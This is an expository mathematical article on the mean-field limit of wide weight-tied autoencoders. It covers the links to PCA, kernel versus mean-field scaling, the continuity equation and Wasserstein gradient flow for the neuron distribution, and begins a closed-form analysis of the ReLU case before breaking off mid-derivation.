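# The mean-field limit of gradient-trained autoencoders: how the training of wide networks reduces to a few differential equations

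## Autoencoders, gradient training and the choice of scaling

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, turns an input vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates into a set of internal activities. Its second half, the decoder, turns those activities back into a vector $\hat x$ of the original size. Training adjusts the weights, the network's free parameters, so that $\hat x$ comes close to $x$ on typical data. The data need no labels, since each input is its own target. People usually train autoencoders to get the internal activities, because these form a representation of the data that no one designed by hand.

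Autoencoders date from the 1980s, but for a long time the firmest results about what they learn concerned linear networks. Phan-Minh Nguyen (2021) studied a nonlinear kind in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders*, and proved that when the hidden layer is very wide and suitably scaled, training follows a nearly deterministic course. This course is called the network's mean-field limit, and in some cases a few differential equations describe it. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field theory replaces the many separate forces on a particle with their average.

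### The network and how it learns

The autoencoders in question have one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. Neuron $i$ computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, $\langle w_i, x\rangle$, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, called the activation. The decoder multiplies the result by an output vector $a_i$ and adds up the contributions:

$$\hat x=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle).$$

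The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The hyperbolic tangent activation, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at $-1$ and $1$. With $\sigma(z)=z$, the whole network is linear.

The loss on one input is half the squared distance between input and output, $\frac12\|\hat x-x\|^2$, and its average over the data distribution is the reconstruction error. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, with step size $\epsilon$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one or a few examples, which takes less computation but is noisier.

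A weight-tied autoencoder uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding, $a_i=w_i$, so the decoder's weight matrix is the transpose of the encoder's. Weight tying is common in practice. In *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019), Thanh Nguyen, Raymond Wong and Chinmay Hegde proved that gradient descent on tied networks can recover the parameters of several standard data models, including mixtures of Gaussians and sparse coding. However, their networks were narrow and started close to the true parameters.

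Width is the other design choice. A bottleneck autoencoder has fewer hidden neurons than input coordinates ($N<d$), so it has to compress the input. An overcomplete autoencoder has more ($N>d$), and its architecture allows it to copy the input.

### Linear autoencoders and principal component analysis

Suppose the data have mean zero. Their covariance matrix $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Following Nguyen, write the covariance as

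$$\mathbb E[xx^\top]=\frac1d\,R\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma_1^2,\dots,\Sigma_d^2)\,R^\top,\qquad \Sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\Sigma_d>0,$$

where the columns of the orthogonal matrix $R$ are the principal directions. The factor $1/d$ keeps the expected squared length of an input equal to the average of the $\Sigma_i^2$, a number of order one however large $d$ is. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the old statistical method of keeping only the directions with the largest variance.

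A linear bottleneck autoencoder with encoder matrix $B$ and decoder matrix $A$ computes $\hat x=ABx$. Since $AB$ has rank at most $N$, the best approximation is again the orthogonal projection onto the first $N$ principal directions. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes the whole error surface when the eigenvalues are distinct and positive. Projecting onto any other set of $N$ principal directions gives a saddle point, because replacing a weaker direction with a stronger omitted one lowers the error. The remaining critical points, where the matrices lose rank, are also saddles, so the surface has no suboptimal local minima in which gradient descent could get stuck.

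The reconstruction error at the minimum is half the variance in the discarded directions, $\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i>N}\Sigma_i^2$ in the notation above. One of Nguyen's simulations used data with $d=200$, where 60 directions have $\Sigma_i^2=1.3$ and the other 140 have $\Sigma_i^2=0.1$. An output of zero would give a reconstruction error of 0.23 on this data, and a linear autoencoder with 60 hidden neurons would reduce it to 0.035.

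The minimum fixes the product $AB$ but not the two factors. For any invertible $C$, replacing $A$ by $AC$ and $B$ by $C^{-1}B$ leaves the output unchanged. The network therefore finds the principal subspace but not the individual directions, and Baldi and Hornik suggested that this was why hidden units in early simulations seemed to contribute equally. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that the linear network learns the individual directions if the size of the weights is penalized, although the penalty also shrinks each direction. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) notes that the optimal projection is a symmetric matrix, which a tied network can represent, so tying the weights does not raise the minimum error here.

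An autoencoder with a single nonlinear hidden layer cannot do better than PCA either, as long as its output layer is linear. Bourlard and Kamp showed this in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* (1988), a year before the paper by Baldi and Hornik, and the later retrospective *Autoencoders reloaded* restates it. Whatever the $N$ hidden activities are, the output is a linear combination of the $N$ decoder vectors, so every reconstruction lies in one $N$-dimensional subspace. The closest point to $x$ in that subspace is the orthogonal projection of $x$, and PCA already picks the best subspace to project onto.

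When $N>d$, this argument does not apply, because the decoder vectors can span the whole space. Without a penalty, exact copying has zero error, and the loss no longer favours any particular representation. Nguyen stresses how this differs from a linear bottleneck, where the error surface has essentially one minimum and the path of training hardly matters. What the weights of a wide nonlinear network encode after training depends on where they start and which path gradient descent takes.

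### The model

The network that Nguyen analysed is tied and overcomplete, and has the output

$$\hat x_N(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \kappa\theta_i\,\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta_i,x\rangle),\qquad \kappa=\sqrt d .$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a vector of $d$ weights belonging to one neuron, and $\kappa\theta_i$ plays the part of the tied vector $w_i$. At step $k$ the training procedure draws a fresh input $x^k$ from the data distribution, never reusing an old one, and updates

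$$\theta_i^{k+1}=\theta_i^k-\epsilon N\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\Big[\tfrac12\|\hat x_N(x^k)-x^k\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N\|\theta_j\|^2\Big].$$

The term with $\lambda\ge0$ is the regularisation penalty, which pulls all weights toward zero. Training uses fresh samples, so there is no gap between training and test data, and overfitting does not arise in the model.

The factor $\kappa=\sqrt d$ compensates for the dimension. A typical input has coordinates of size about $1/\sqrt d$, and so does a weight vector of length one. If the weight vector is randomly oriented, the $d$ products in $\langle\theta_i,x\rangle$ have size about $1/d$ and random signs, so their sum is only about $1/\sqrt d$. Multiplying by $\sqrt d$ brings the argument of $\sigma$ back to order one, so the nonlinearity has an effect. Nguyen checks this choice with a ReLU network whose weights are independent Gaussians of variance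 $2/d$ per coordinate. In the limit of many such neurons, the parts of $\theta_i$ perpendicular to $x$ average out, the part along $x$ remains, and the output is exactly $x$. Each $\theta_i$ has a length of about $\sqrt2$ in any dimension.

Carrying out the differentiation shows what the two factors of $N$ do. With $e^k=\hat x_N(x^k)-x^k$ for the current error vector and $z_i^k=\langle\kappa\theta_i^k,x^k\rangle$ for the input to neuron $i$'s activation, the update becomes

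$$\theta_i^{k+1}=\theta_i^k-\epsilon\Big[\kappa\,\sigma(z_i^k)\,e^k+\kappa^2\sigma'(z_i^k)\,\langle\theta_i^k,e^k\rangle\,x^k+2\lambda\theta_i^k\Big].$$

The multiplier $N$ cancels both the $1/N$ in the output and the $1/N$ in the penalty. The width now enters only through $e^k$, which is also the only way one neuron affects another. Each neuron therefore depends on the others only through the output they all produce together.

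### From gradient steps to differential equations

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives a quantity's rate of change in terms of its present value. In $dy/dt=-y$, for example, $y$ shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. The solution is $y(t)=y(0)e^{-t}$, so the starting value $y(0)$ determines $y$ at all later times.

When the step size $\epsilon$ is very small, gradient descent is already close to a smooth system of ODEs for all the weights. Dividing the update by $\epsilon$ gives the change in $\theta_i$ per unit of training time $t=k\epsilon$. The network is trained on many fresh inputs before its weights move noticeably, so the random bracket in the update averages out to its expected value. A single bracket can have length of order $\sqrt d$ although its average is of order one, which is why the step size has to shrink as the dimension grows.

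That system is still very large. In the simulation with $d=200$, Nguyen used $N=10{,}000$ neurons, which makes two million weights. But the output is an average over all the neurons, and such averages fluctuate little, so one can replace the neurons with the probability distribution they come from. The next section covers the equation for how this distribution evolves. If the data are symmetric enough, a few numbers determine the distribution. Here they are the typical size of the weights along the 60 strong directions and the typical size along the 140 weak ones. Reducing training to ODEs means replacing the two million weights with these two numbers and solving their equations, which gives the reconstruction error at every moment.

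### Why $1/N$ and not $1/\sqrt N$

Other scalings also have infinite-width limits, which lead to different theories. Counting orders of magnitude with $d$ held fixed shows where they differ.

When the output is scaled by $1/N$ and the gradients are left unscaled, each neuron's gradient is of order $1/N$, so the neuron moves by about $1/N$ in one unit of training time. Summed over $N$ neurons, each with weight $1/N$, these movements change the output by only about $1/N$, which is negligible for large $N$. Multiplying the gradient by $N$ is equivalent to training $N$ times faster, so each neuron and the output then change by order one in the same unit of time.

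If we divide the output by $\sqrt N$ without rescaling the gradient, each neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt N$. The output still changes by order one, because $N$ coordinated movements, each with weight $1/\sqrt N$, add up to $N\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}=1$.

| Factor on the output | Factor on the gradient | Movement of one neuron | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/N$ | 1 | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |
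| $1/N$ | $N$ (mean-field) | 1 | 1 |
| $1/\sqrt N$ | 1 (kernel regime) | $1/\sqrt N$ | 1 |

In the last row, the network fits its data while each neuron stays close to its starting point. Second-order effects of the movement contribute about $N\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac1N=1/\sqrt N$, which vanishes for wide networks, so the output is approximately linear in the weights. This is the kernel regime, also called lazy training. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2027) makes the same distinction. It says that kernel theories give sharp predictions for wide networks but describe a regime in which features change little, while mean-field theories describe how the neurons move. Under mean-field scaling, the second-order effects are of order one, so a linear approximation around the starting point is not accurate.

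Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders*, worked out the kernel regime for ReLU autoencoders. They used untied weights, random at the start, a fixed set of $n$ training inputs of length one, and an output factor of $1/\sqrt{Nd}$. When only the encoder learns, they proved that no encoder vector ever travels further than a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, where the constant depends on the data and on the initial error. If $U$ collects the network's outputs on the training inputs $X$, its evolution is

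$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{vec}(U)=K\,\mathrm{vec}(X-U),$$

where vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector and $K$ is the kernel, a matrix that measures how a gradient step on one training input changes the output on another. In a very wide network $K$ keeps its initial value throughout training. This too is an ODE, and an easy one: it is linear, and if the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is positive, the training error decays exponentially to zero.

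Networks trained under this scaling handle new inputs poorly. In the infinite-width limit, the learned part of the reconstruction is a combination of the training inputs, weighted by their similarity to the new input under the fixed kernel. After training on a single example, the network reconstructs nearby inputs as that example and distant inputs as noise left over from the random initial weights. Nguyen and colleagues connect this to the memorisation that others had observed in overcomplete autoencoders. The hidden neurons compute nearly the same random features after training as before, so this limit is of little use for studying which features a network learns.

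Tied weights do not fit this scheme well. In the untied network the random signs of the decoder make the initial contributions cancel, leaving a sum of order $\sqrt N$. In a tied ReLU network each neuron's contribution $w_i\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)$ has a positive average component along $x$, the sum grows like $N$, and dividing by $\sqrt N$ would let the output blow up. For the tied case Nguyen and colleagues accordingly divided by $N$. They computed the expected squared error of an untrained network whose tied vectors have independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $s^2$. For an input of length one it is

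$$\Big(\frac{s^2}{2}-1\Big)^2+\frac{(2d+3)\,s^4}{4N}.$$

At $s^2=2$ the first term vanishes and the error is $(2d+3)/N$, about 0.04 for $d=200$ and $N=10{,}000$. A wide tied network can thus copy its input before any training, which raised the suspicion that training such networks might be degenerate.

The formula limits that worry, because it gives this result only when the weights start at exactly the right variance. Nguyen's simulation with the same $d$ and $N$ started at $s^2=0.04$, where the first term is 0.96 and the untrained network reproduces almost none of its input. The weights must grow by a factor of about seven before the network copies its input. This is a change of order one in every neuron, which a theory that keeps the weights nearly frozen cannot describe.

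## The distribution of neurons and the equation it follows

The output of the tied network is an average over its neurons, so it stays the same if neuron 3 and neuron 7 trade places. Training respects this symmetry too. If two networks start with the same weight vectors in a different order and see the same inputs, their weight vectors still differ only in order after every gradient step. To know the output, then, we only need to know how many neurons lie in each region of weight space. The empirical distribution of the neurons records this:

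$$\hat\rho_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_{\theta_i},$$

where $\delta_\theta$ is a unit of probability concentrated at the point $\theta$. Now define an output for any probability distribution $\rho$ over weight vectors:

$$\hat x(x;\rho)=\int \kappa\theta\,\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

Setting $\rho=\hat\rho_N$ gives back the finite network exactly, while a smooth $\rho$ describes a network with infinitely many neurons.

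### The risk as a function of the distribution

The expected loss, or risk, also depends on the weights only through $\rho$. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, built their analysis on this fact for networks with a single output number. The third author is the Nguyen of the autoencoder paper, which extends the framework to vector outputs. To get the formula, expand the square in the loss:

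$$\tfrac12\|\hat x-x\|^2=\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\langle\hat x,x\rangle+\tfrac12\|\hat x\|^2 .$$

The output is linear in $\rho$, so the middle term becomes a single integral over $\rho$ and the last a double integral. With the regularisation penalty included, the risk is

$$\mathcal R_\lambda(\rho)=\tfrac12\mathbb E\|x\|^2+\int V(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)+\tfrac12\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta)\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

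$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle\,\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\big]+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

$$U(\theta,\theta')=\kappa^2\langle\theta,\theta'\rangle\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta',x\rangle)\big].$$

For $\lambda=0$ this is the reconstruction error. The potential $V$ depends on a single neuron and, apart from the penalty, is low when the neuron's contribution to the output points along the input. The interaction $U$ depends on a pair of neurons and is large and positive when both respond to the same inputs with similar output vectors, so it discourages duplication.

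As a function of $\rho$, the risk is convex. Take two distributions $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ and mix them as $(1-s)\rho_0+s\rho_1$. Along this line the risk is a quadratic function of $s$, and its second derivative is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x(x;\rho_1)-\hat x(x;\rho_0)\|^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The risk is not convex in the weights. The smallest example has one input coordinate of variance 1, a linear activation, no penalty and one neuron, with loss $\frac12(1-\theta^2)^2$. Both $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$ copy the input perfectly, but their midpoint $\theta=0$ outputs zero and has loss $\frac12$. If we mix the distributions concentrated at these two weights instead of averaging the weights, half of the neurons sit at $1$ and half at $-1$, and the network still copies its input.

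Mei and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the lowest risk $N$ neurons can reach differs from the lowest risk over all distributions by at most a constant divided by $N$, so replacing the neurons of a wide network with a distribution changes the lowest attainable risk very little. This result does not establish whether gradient descent finds either minimum.

### From one neuron to the whole distribution

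For the finite network, the integrals in $\mathcal R_\lambda$ are sums. The training rule multiplies the gradient for neuron $i$ by $N$, and averaging over the random input gives

$$N\nabla_{\theta_i}\Big[\frac1N\sum_j V(\theta_j)+\frac1{2N^2}\sum_{j,l}U(\theta_j,\theta_l)\Big]=\nabla V(\theta_i)+\frac1N\sum_j\nabla_1U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

where $\nabla_1$ is the gradient in the first argument. The factor $\frac12$ disappears because $\theta_i$ occurs in both slots of $U$, which is symmetric. What remains of the interaction is an average over neurons. Define

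$$W(\theta;\rho)=\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

the potential at $\theta$ that all the neurons together produce. As the step size shrinks, training then approaches the system

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\nabla\big[V(\theta_i)+W(\theta_i;\hat\rho_N)\big],\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

in which the gradient acts on the position $\theta_i$ and leaves the distribution alone.

Suppose the starting weights are independent draws from a distribution $\rho_0$. By the law of large numbers, $\hat\rho_N$ is close to $\rho_0$ at the start when $N$ is large. If it also stays close to some deterministic $\rho_t$ later on, we can put $\rho_t$ in its place, and every neuron follows the same equation:

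$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\big[V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho_t)\big],\qquad \theta(0)\sim\rho_0,\qquad \rho_t=\mathrm{Law}(\theta(t)).$$

Here $\mathrm{Law}(\theta(t))$ means the probability distribution of $\theta(t)$. The only randomness left is the starting point.

A neuron's motion depends on $\rho_t$, but the last condition requires $\rho_t$ to be the distribution of neurons that have moved this way. We can think of this as a fixed-point problem. We could guess a path of distributions, compute the force it produces at each time, move a large population of neurons under that force, and record their distribution. The guess is right if the recorded path equals the guessed one. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) uses a fixed-point argument to prove that there is only one solution in its setting.

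They also proved that any fixed number of neurons become independent of one another as $N$ grows, each with distribution $\rho_t$. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. The neurons start independent and remain nearly independent because they interact only through the shared output, which hardly fluctuates when $N$ is large.

The single-neuron equation implies an equation for $\rho_t$ itself. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derive it by following the average of a smooth test function $\phi$ over the neurons. By the chain rule, $\phi(\theta_i)$ changes at the rate $\langle\nabla\phi(\theta_i),d\theta_i/dt\rangle$. Inserting the velocity and averaging gives

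$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\phi(\theta)\,\rho_t(d\theta)=-\int\big\langle\nabla\phi(\theta),\,\nabla[V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho_t)]\big\rangle\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

This is the weak form of the equation. It has to hold for every bounded test function with bounded gradient. If $\rho_t$ has a density, integration by parts moves the derivative off $\phi$ and gives the strong form, the continuity equation:

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\mathrm{div}_\theta\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta[V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho_t)]\big).$$

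The divergence measures net flow out of a point, so the equation expresses conservation of mass, meaning the probability in a region changes only by flow across its boundary. Mei and colleagues' equation has an extra factor of 2 on the right because their loss lacks the $\frac12$.

The weak form applies even to a distribution of $N$ separate points, which has no density. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden point out that $\hat\rho_N$ satisfies the equation when the network follows the exact gradient in continuous time. In that case, a finite network and its mean-field limit satisfy the same equation and differ only in their starting distribution. How well the limit approximates the network depends on how much training magnifies that initial difference, and on the errors from finite steps and random inputs.

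### Steepest descent in the space of distributions

The same equation arises if we ask how to lower $\mathcal R_\lambda$ as fast as possible while charging for the distance that neurons travel. The 2-Wasserstein distance measures this cost. It is

$$W_2(\rho,\rho')=\Big(\inf\ \mathbb E\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a random $\theta$ from $\rho$ with a random $\theta'$ from $\rho'$. (The subscript distinguishes it from the potential $W$.) For two sets of $N$ neurons, one matches each neuron in one set to a neuron in the other so that the mean squared displacement is as small as possible. For a short time $\tau$, the solution of the continuity equation is approximately

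$$\rho_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_{\rho}\Big\{\mathcal R_\lambda(\rho)+\frac1{2\tau}W_2(\rho,\rho_t)^2\Big\}.$$

Mathematicians call such an evolution a Wasserstein gradient flow. Chizat and Bach (2018) show in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that multiplying the gradient by $N$ in the training rule is equivalent to weighting each neuron's squared displacement by $1/N$. The squared distance that the $N$ neurons travel is then their mean squared displacement, as in $W_2$.

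A gradient flow can only lower its objective. Here the rate is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathcal R_\lambda(\rho_t)=-\int\big\|\nabla[V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho_t)]\big\|^2\rho_t(d\theta).$$

The convexity of $\mathcal R_\lambda$ does not by itself guarantee that the flow ends at a global minimum. Convexity concerns mixtures of distributions, and moving along a mixture can take neurons out of one region and make them appear in another without their crossing the space between. Gradient descent, however, moves neurons continuously. Mei and colleagues note that while the neurons occupy two separate regions, the fraction in each cannot change, even if a different split would lower the risk.

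The flow stops when $\nabla[V+W]=0$ wherever there are neurons. For a global minimum, every neuron must be at a point where $V+W$ takes its lowest value over the entire weight space. A distribution can therefore be stationary even if $V+W$ is lower in a region without neurons, because each neuron moves only according to the gradient at its own position.

### A one-dimensional autoencoder solved in full

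Consider data with a single coordinate of variance 1, a linear activation and no penalty. Since $d=1$, $\kappa=1$. The output is

$$\hat x=\frac1N\sum_i\theta_i\cdot\theta_i x=m\,x,\qquad m=\frac1N\sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

and the reconstruction error is $\frac12(1-m)^2$. The general formulas give $V(\theta)=-\theta^2$ and $U(\theta,\theta')=\theta^2\theta'^2$. Averaging $U$ over the second neuron gives $W(\theta;\rho)=m\theta^2$, so

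$$V(\theta)+W(\theta;\rho)=-(1-m)\,\theta^2 .$$

While $m<1$, this potential is a hill that peaks at zero, and neurons on both sides move outward. Their movement increases $m$, which flattens the hill. At $m=1$ the potential is flat and the neurons stop. The neurons thus shape the potential that moves them, which is the self-consistency in its simplest form.

Each neuron obeys $d\theta/dt=2(1-m)\theta$. The 2 reflects the tied weight, which affects the output both as an encoder and as a decoder. The continuity equation is $\partial_t\rho_t=-\partial_\theta[2(1-m)\theta\rho_t]$. Choosing $\phi(\theta)=\theta^2$ in the weak form gives the equation for $m$. (This $\phi$ is unbounded, but the step is valid when the weights have a finite second moment.)

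$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\int2\theta\cdot2(1-m)\theta\,\rho_t(d\theta)=4m(1-m).$$

This is the logistic equation. It implies that the ratio $m/(1-m)$ grows by a factor of $e^{4t}$:

$$m(t)=\frac{m(0)\,e^{4t}}{1-m(0)+m(0)\,e^{4t}} .$$

From $m(0)=0.1$ the ratio starts at $1/9$ and has to reach 1 for $m$ to be 0.5. This happens when $e^{4t}=9$, at $t=\ln(9)/4\approx0.55$.

The solution also gives the full distribution of the weights. At any moment, all the weights grow at the same relative rate, so $\theta_i(t)=\theta_i(0)\sqrt{m(t)/m(0)}$. If the weights start as a Gaussian with variance 0.1, their limiting distribution stays Gaussian with variance $m(t)$. No weight changes sign, so the fraction of positive weights stays constant, which is an instance of the mass conservation above.

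The case $m(0)=0$ shows that a stationary distribution need not be optimal. If all the neurons start at zero, the gradient there is zero and they don't move. But the potential is then $-\theta^2$, which is lower at every other point than at zero, so the condition for a minimum fails.

Under exact gradient flow, the equation for $m$ holds for any number of neurons $N$, so we did not take $N$ to infinity in this calculation. The width affects $m$ only through its random starting value. With independent Gaussian weights of variance 0.1, $m(0)$ has mean 0.1 and standard deviation $0.1\sqrt{2/N}$. For $N=100$ the standard deviation is about 0.014, and a deviation of that size shifts the time at which $m$ reaches 0.5 by about 0.04. For $N=10{,}000$ the shift is about 0.004. A small initial error in $m$ grows by a factor of up to 2.8, reaching its maximum when $m$ passes 0.5, and then shrinks to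 zero as $m$ approaches 1.

In the kernel regime, the network's output follows an equation in which a fixed kernel multiplies the error. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derive an equation of the same form, but its kernel depends on $\rho_t$ and changes as the neurons move. In the example, the error is $1-m$ and the kernel is $4m$, which rises from 0.4 to 4 during training. If the kernel stayed at 0.4, the equation would be $dm/dt=0.4(1-m)$, and $m$ would reach 0.5 only at $t\approx1.47$, almost three times as late as with the changing kernel.

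### The limit theorems of 2018

The four papers of 2018 reached this description within weeks of each other, largely independently. They covered different training procedures and made different assumptions.

Mei and colleagues analysed SGD that uses each example once. They proved that $\hat\rho_N$ converges to $\rho_t$ as the width grows and the step size shrinks, and gave an explicit error bound for finite widths. They assumed that each neuron's contribution to the output is bounded, and that the gradients of $V$ and $U$ are bounded and Lipschitz. A function is Lipschitz if its change between any two points is at most a constant times the distance between them.

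Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also worked with SGD. They required a bounded, twice differentiable activation and bounds on the moments of the data and of the initial weights, but did not assume that the network's gradient is bounded or Lipschitz. Their step size is proportional to $1/N$, so a wider network takes more steps to reach the same training time. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with widths from 1,000 to 250,000. The histograms of the output-layer weights were nearly identical at widths of 10,000 and above.

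Chizat and Bach studied exact gradient flow, allowing nonsmooth penalties and losses other than the squared loss. They proved convergence to the Wasserstein gradient flow but gave no convergence rate. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also described the random fluctuations around the limit. They used formal asymptotic arguments and wrote that they were confident rigorous proofs were achievable.

### When training reaches the global minimum

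Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's argument for global convergence shows what prevents neurons from missing a good region. In their networks each neuron has an output weight $c$ of its own in addition to its inner parameters $z$, and contributes $c\,\hat\varphi(x,z)$ to the output. The potential $V+W$ then takes the form $c\,\hat V(z)$, where $\hat V(z)$ is the average of the current error times $\hat\varphi(x,z)$. The two parts of the neuron move according to

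$$\frac{dc}{dt}=-\hat V(z),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=-c\,\nabla\hat V(z).$$

Suppose that training converges and $\hat V$ is positive somewhere in the limit. At a stationary point $\hat V$ must be zero wherever there are neurons, so the limit has no neurons in the region where $\hat V$ is positive. But if the initial distribution covers all values of $z$, it still covers them at every finite time, so some neurons remain close to the peak of $\hat V$ in that region. Their output weights fall steadily. Once $c$ is negative, the second equation pushes $z$ uphill toward the peak, so these neurons stay and gain influence, which contradicts the region being empty in the limit. The same reasoning rules out negative values. So $\hat V$ is zero everywhere, which means the remaining error is uncorrelated with anything a neuron could compute. If the neurons are rich enough to detect any error and the network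 can represent the target, the error is zero.

Chizat and Bach proved a version of this that also covers some networks without separate output weights. It requires each neuron's contribution and the penalty to be 2-homogeneous, meaning that doubling the neuron's parameters multiplies both by four. A neuron pointing in a useful direction then grows, which has the same effect in the proof as the falling $c$. The initial distribution must include neurons in every direction, as a uniform distribution on a sphere does. No finite set of neurons can meet this condition in two or more dimensions, so the guarantee holds only in the infinite-width limit. In their experiment with two-dimensional ReLU neurons and labels generated by a network of 4 neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

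Both results assume that the flow converges. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden could not rule out that some weights diverge to infinity, though they did not expect this from most starting points and suggested a penalty to prevent it. Neither result bounds how long convergence takes.

Mei and colleagues avoided having to assume convergence by adding Gaussian noise and a penalty to every SGD step, which spreads the neurons over the whole space. The flow then has a single stationary distribution and converges to it. The noise raises the final risk by an amount proportional to the dimension of a neuron's parameters divided by the inverse temperature, so the noise has to be weak when the dimension is high. The time needed to converge does not depend on the network's width, but their proof suggests that it generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

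SGD without added noise can fail. In one example, the network had to distinguish two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different spreads, in dimension $d=320$ with $N=800$ neurons. With an activation that first falls and then rises, training ended at a low or a high risk depending on whether the weight vectors started with a typical length of 0.1 or 0.4. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, so it can describe training accurately even when training fails.

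Tied autoencoders fit these theorems badly. A tied neuron has no separate output weight, so the argument with $c$ and $z$ does not apply. With a tanh activation, its contribution is also not homogeneous. A tied ReLU neuron is 2-homogeneous, because $\theta$ appears once outside the activation and once inside, but the kink of the ReLU violates the smoothness that Chizat and Bach assume. They avoided the same problem in ordinary ReLU networks by changing how the weights enter. The noisy-SGD theorem needs bounded contributions, and a tied neuron's contribution grows with $\theta$. Nguyen did not need a general theorem for the ReLU autoencoder, because an explicit solution shows directly where training ends.

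General theory has advanced slowly since then. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) report that researchers have recently obtained polynomial convergence rates for mean-field ReLU networks, but only near the minimum and under smoothness assumptions on the minimising distribution. They describe guarantees for finite-width gradient descent as still largely open.

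### Why the equation is hard to solve

The continuity equation describes a density over all possible weight vectors, a space with $d$ dimensions. For $d=200$, a grid with only ten points along each axis would have $10^{200}$ points, far too many to compute on. Simulating a large sample of neurons moving under the equation avoids the grid, but it is equivalent to training a wide network.

The toy case avoided this because the rate of change of $m$ depended on $m$ alone. The same holds for a linear tied network in $d$ dimensions, with the matrix of second moments $\int\theta\theta^\top\rho_t(d\theta)$ in place of $m$. With a nonlinear activation, the rate of change of the second moments generally depends on other features of $\rho_t$ too, because the forces involve averages such as $\mathbb E[\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta',x\rangle)]$, which are not polynomials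 in the weights. The equations for those features depend on still more features.

If the data distribution and $\rho_0$ are both unchanged by rotation, then so is $\rho_t$, and only the distribution of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors remains unknown. This simplification does not apply to a finite network, because no finite set of nonzero weight vectors is unchanged by every rotation. For the task with two Gaussian clouds, Mei and colleagues used this symmetry to reduce the equation to one dimension. Its numerical solution matched the histograms of weight lengths from SGD with $d=40$ and $N=800$. When the clouds differed only within a subspace, two lengths per neuron were enough, one inside the subspace and one outside.

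Even then, the remaining equation describes a whole distribution of lengths, and Mei and colleagues solved it numerically. According to Nguyen, no earlier work on the mean-field limit had found a specific high-dimensional case with a closed-form solution, and the tied ReLU autoencoder on Gaussian data is such a case.

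## The ReLU autoencoder: one equation per principal direction, and what it learns

In a ReLU network the second moments of the weights do follow a closed set of ODEs if the weights and the data are both symmetric about zero. The ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an even part,

$$\sigma(a)=\tfrac12a+\tfrac12|a|,$$

and under these symmetries the even part cancels. What remains behaves like a linear network. Nguyen proved the resulting formulas for Gaussian data by another route. The cancellation argument is shorter and makes it easier to see what each assumption contributes.

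### Two cancellations

Suppose the neuron distribution $\rho$ stays the same when every weight vector $\theta$ changes sign. Then each neuron $\theta$ has a partner $-\theta$. With $a=\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle$, the two together contribute

$$\kappa\theta\,\sigma(a)-\kappa\theta\,\sigma(-a)=\kappa\theta\,a .$$

One of the partners is silent on any given input, and the sign of $a$ decides which, but their sum is linear in $x$. Averaging over all the neurons gives

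$$\hat x(x;\rho)=Ax,\qquad A=\frac d2\int\theta\theta^\top\rho(d\theta).$$

The force on a single neuron comes from the potential $V+W$. Apart from the penalty, this is the average over the data of the inner product between the neuron's contribution and the current error $\hat x-x=-(I-A)x$:

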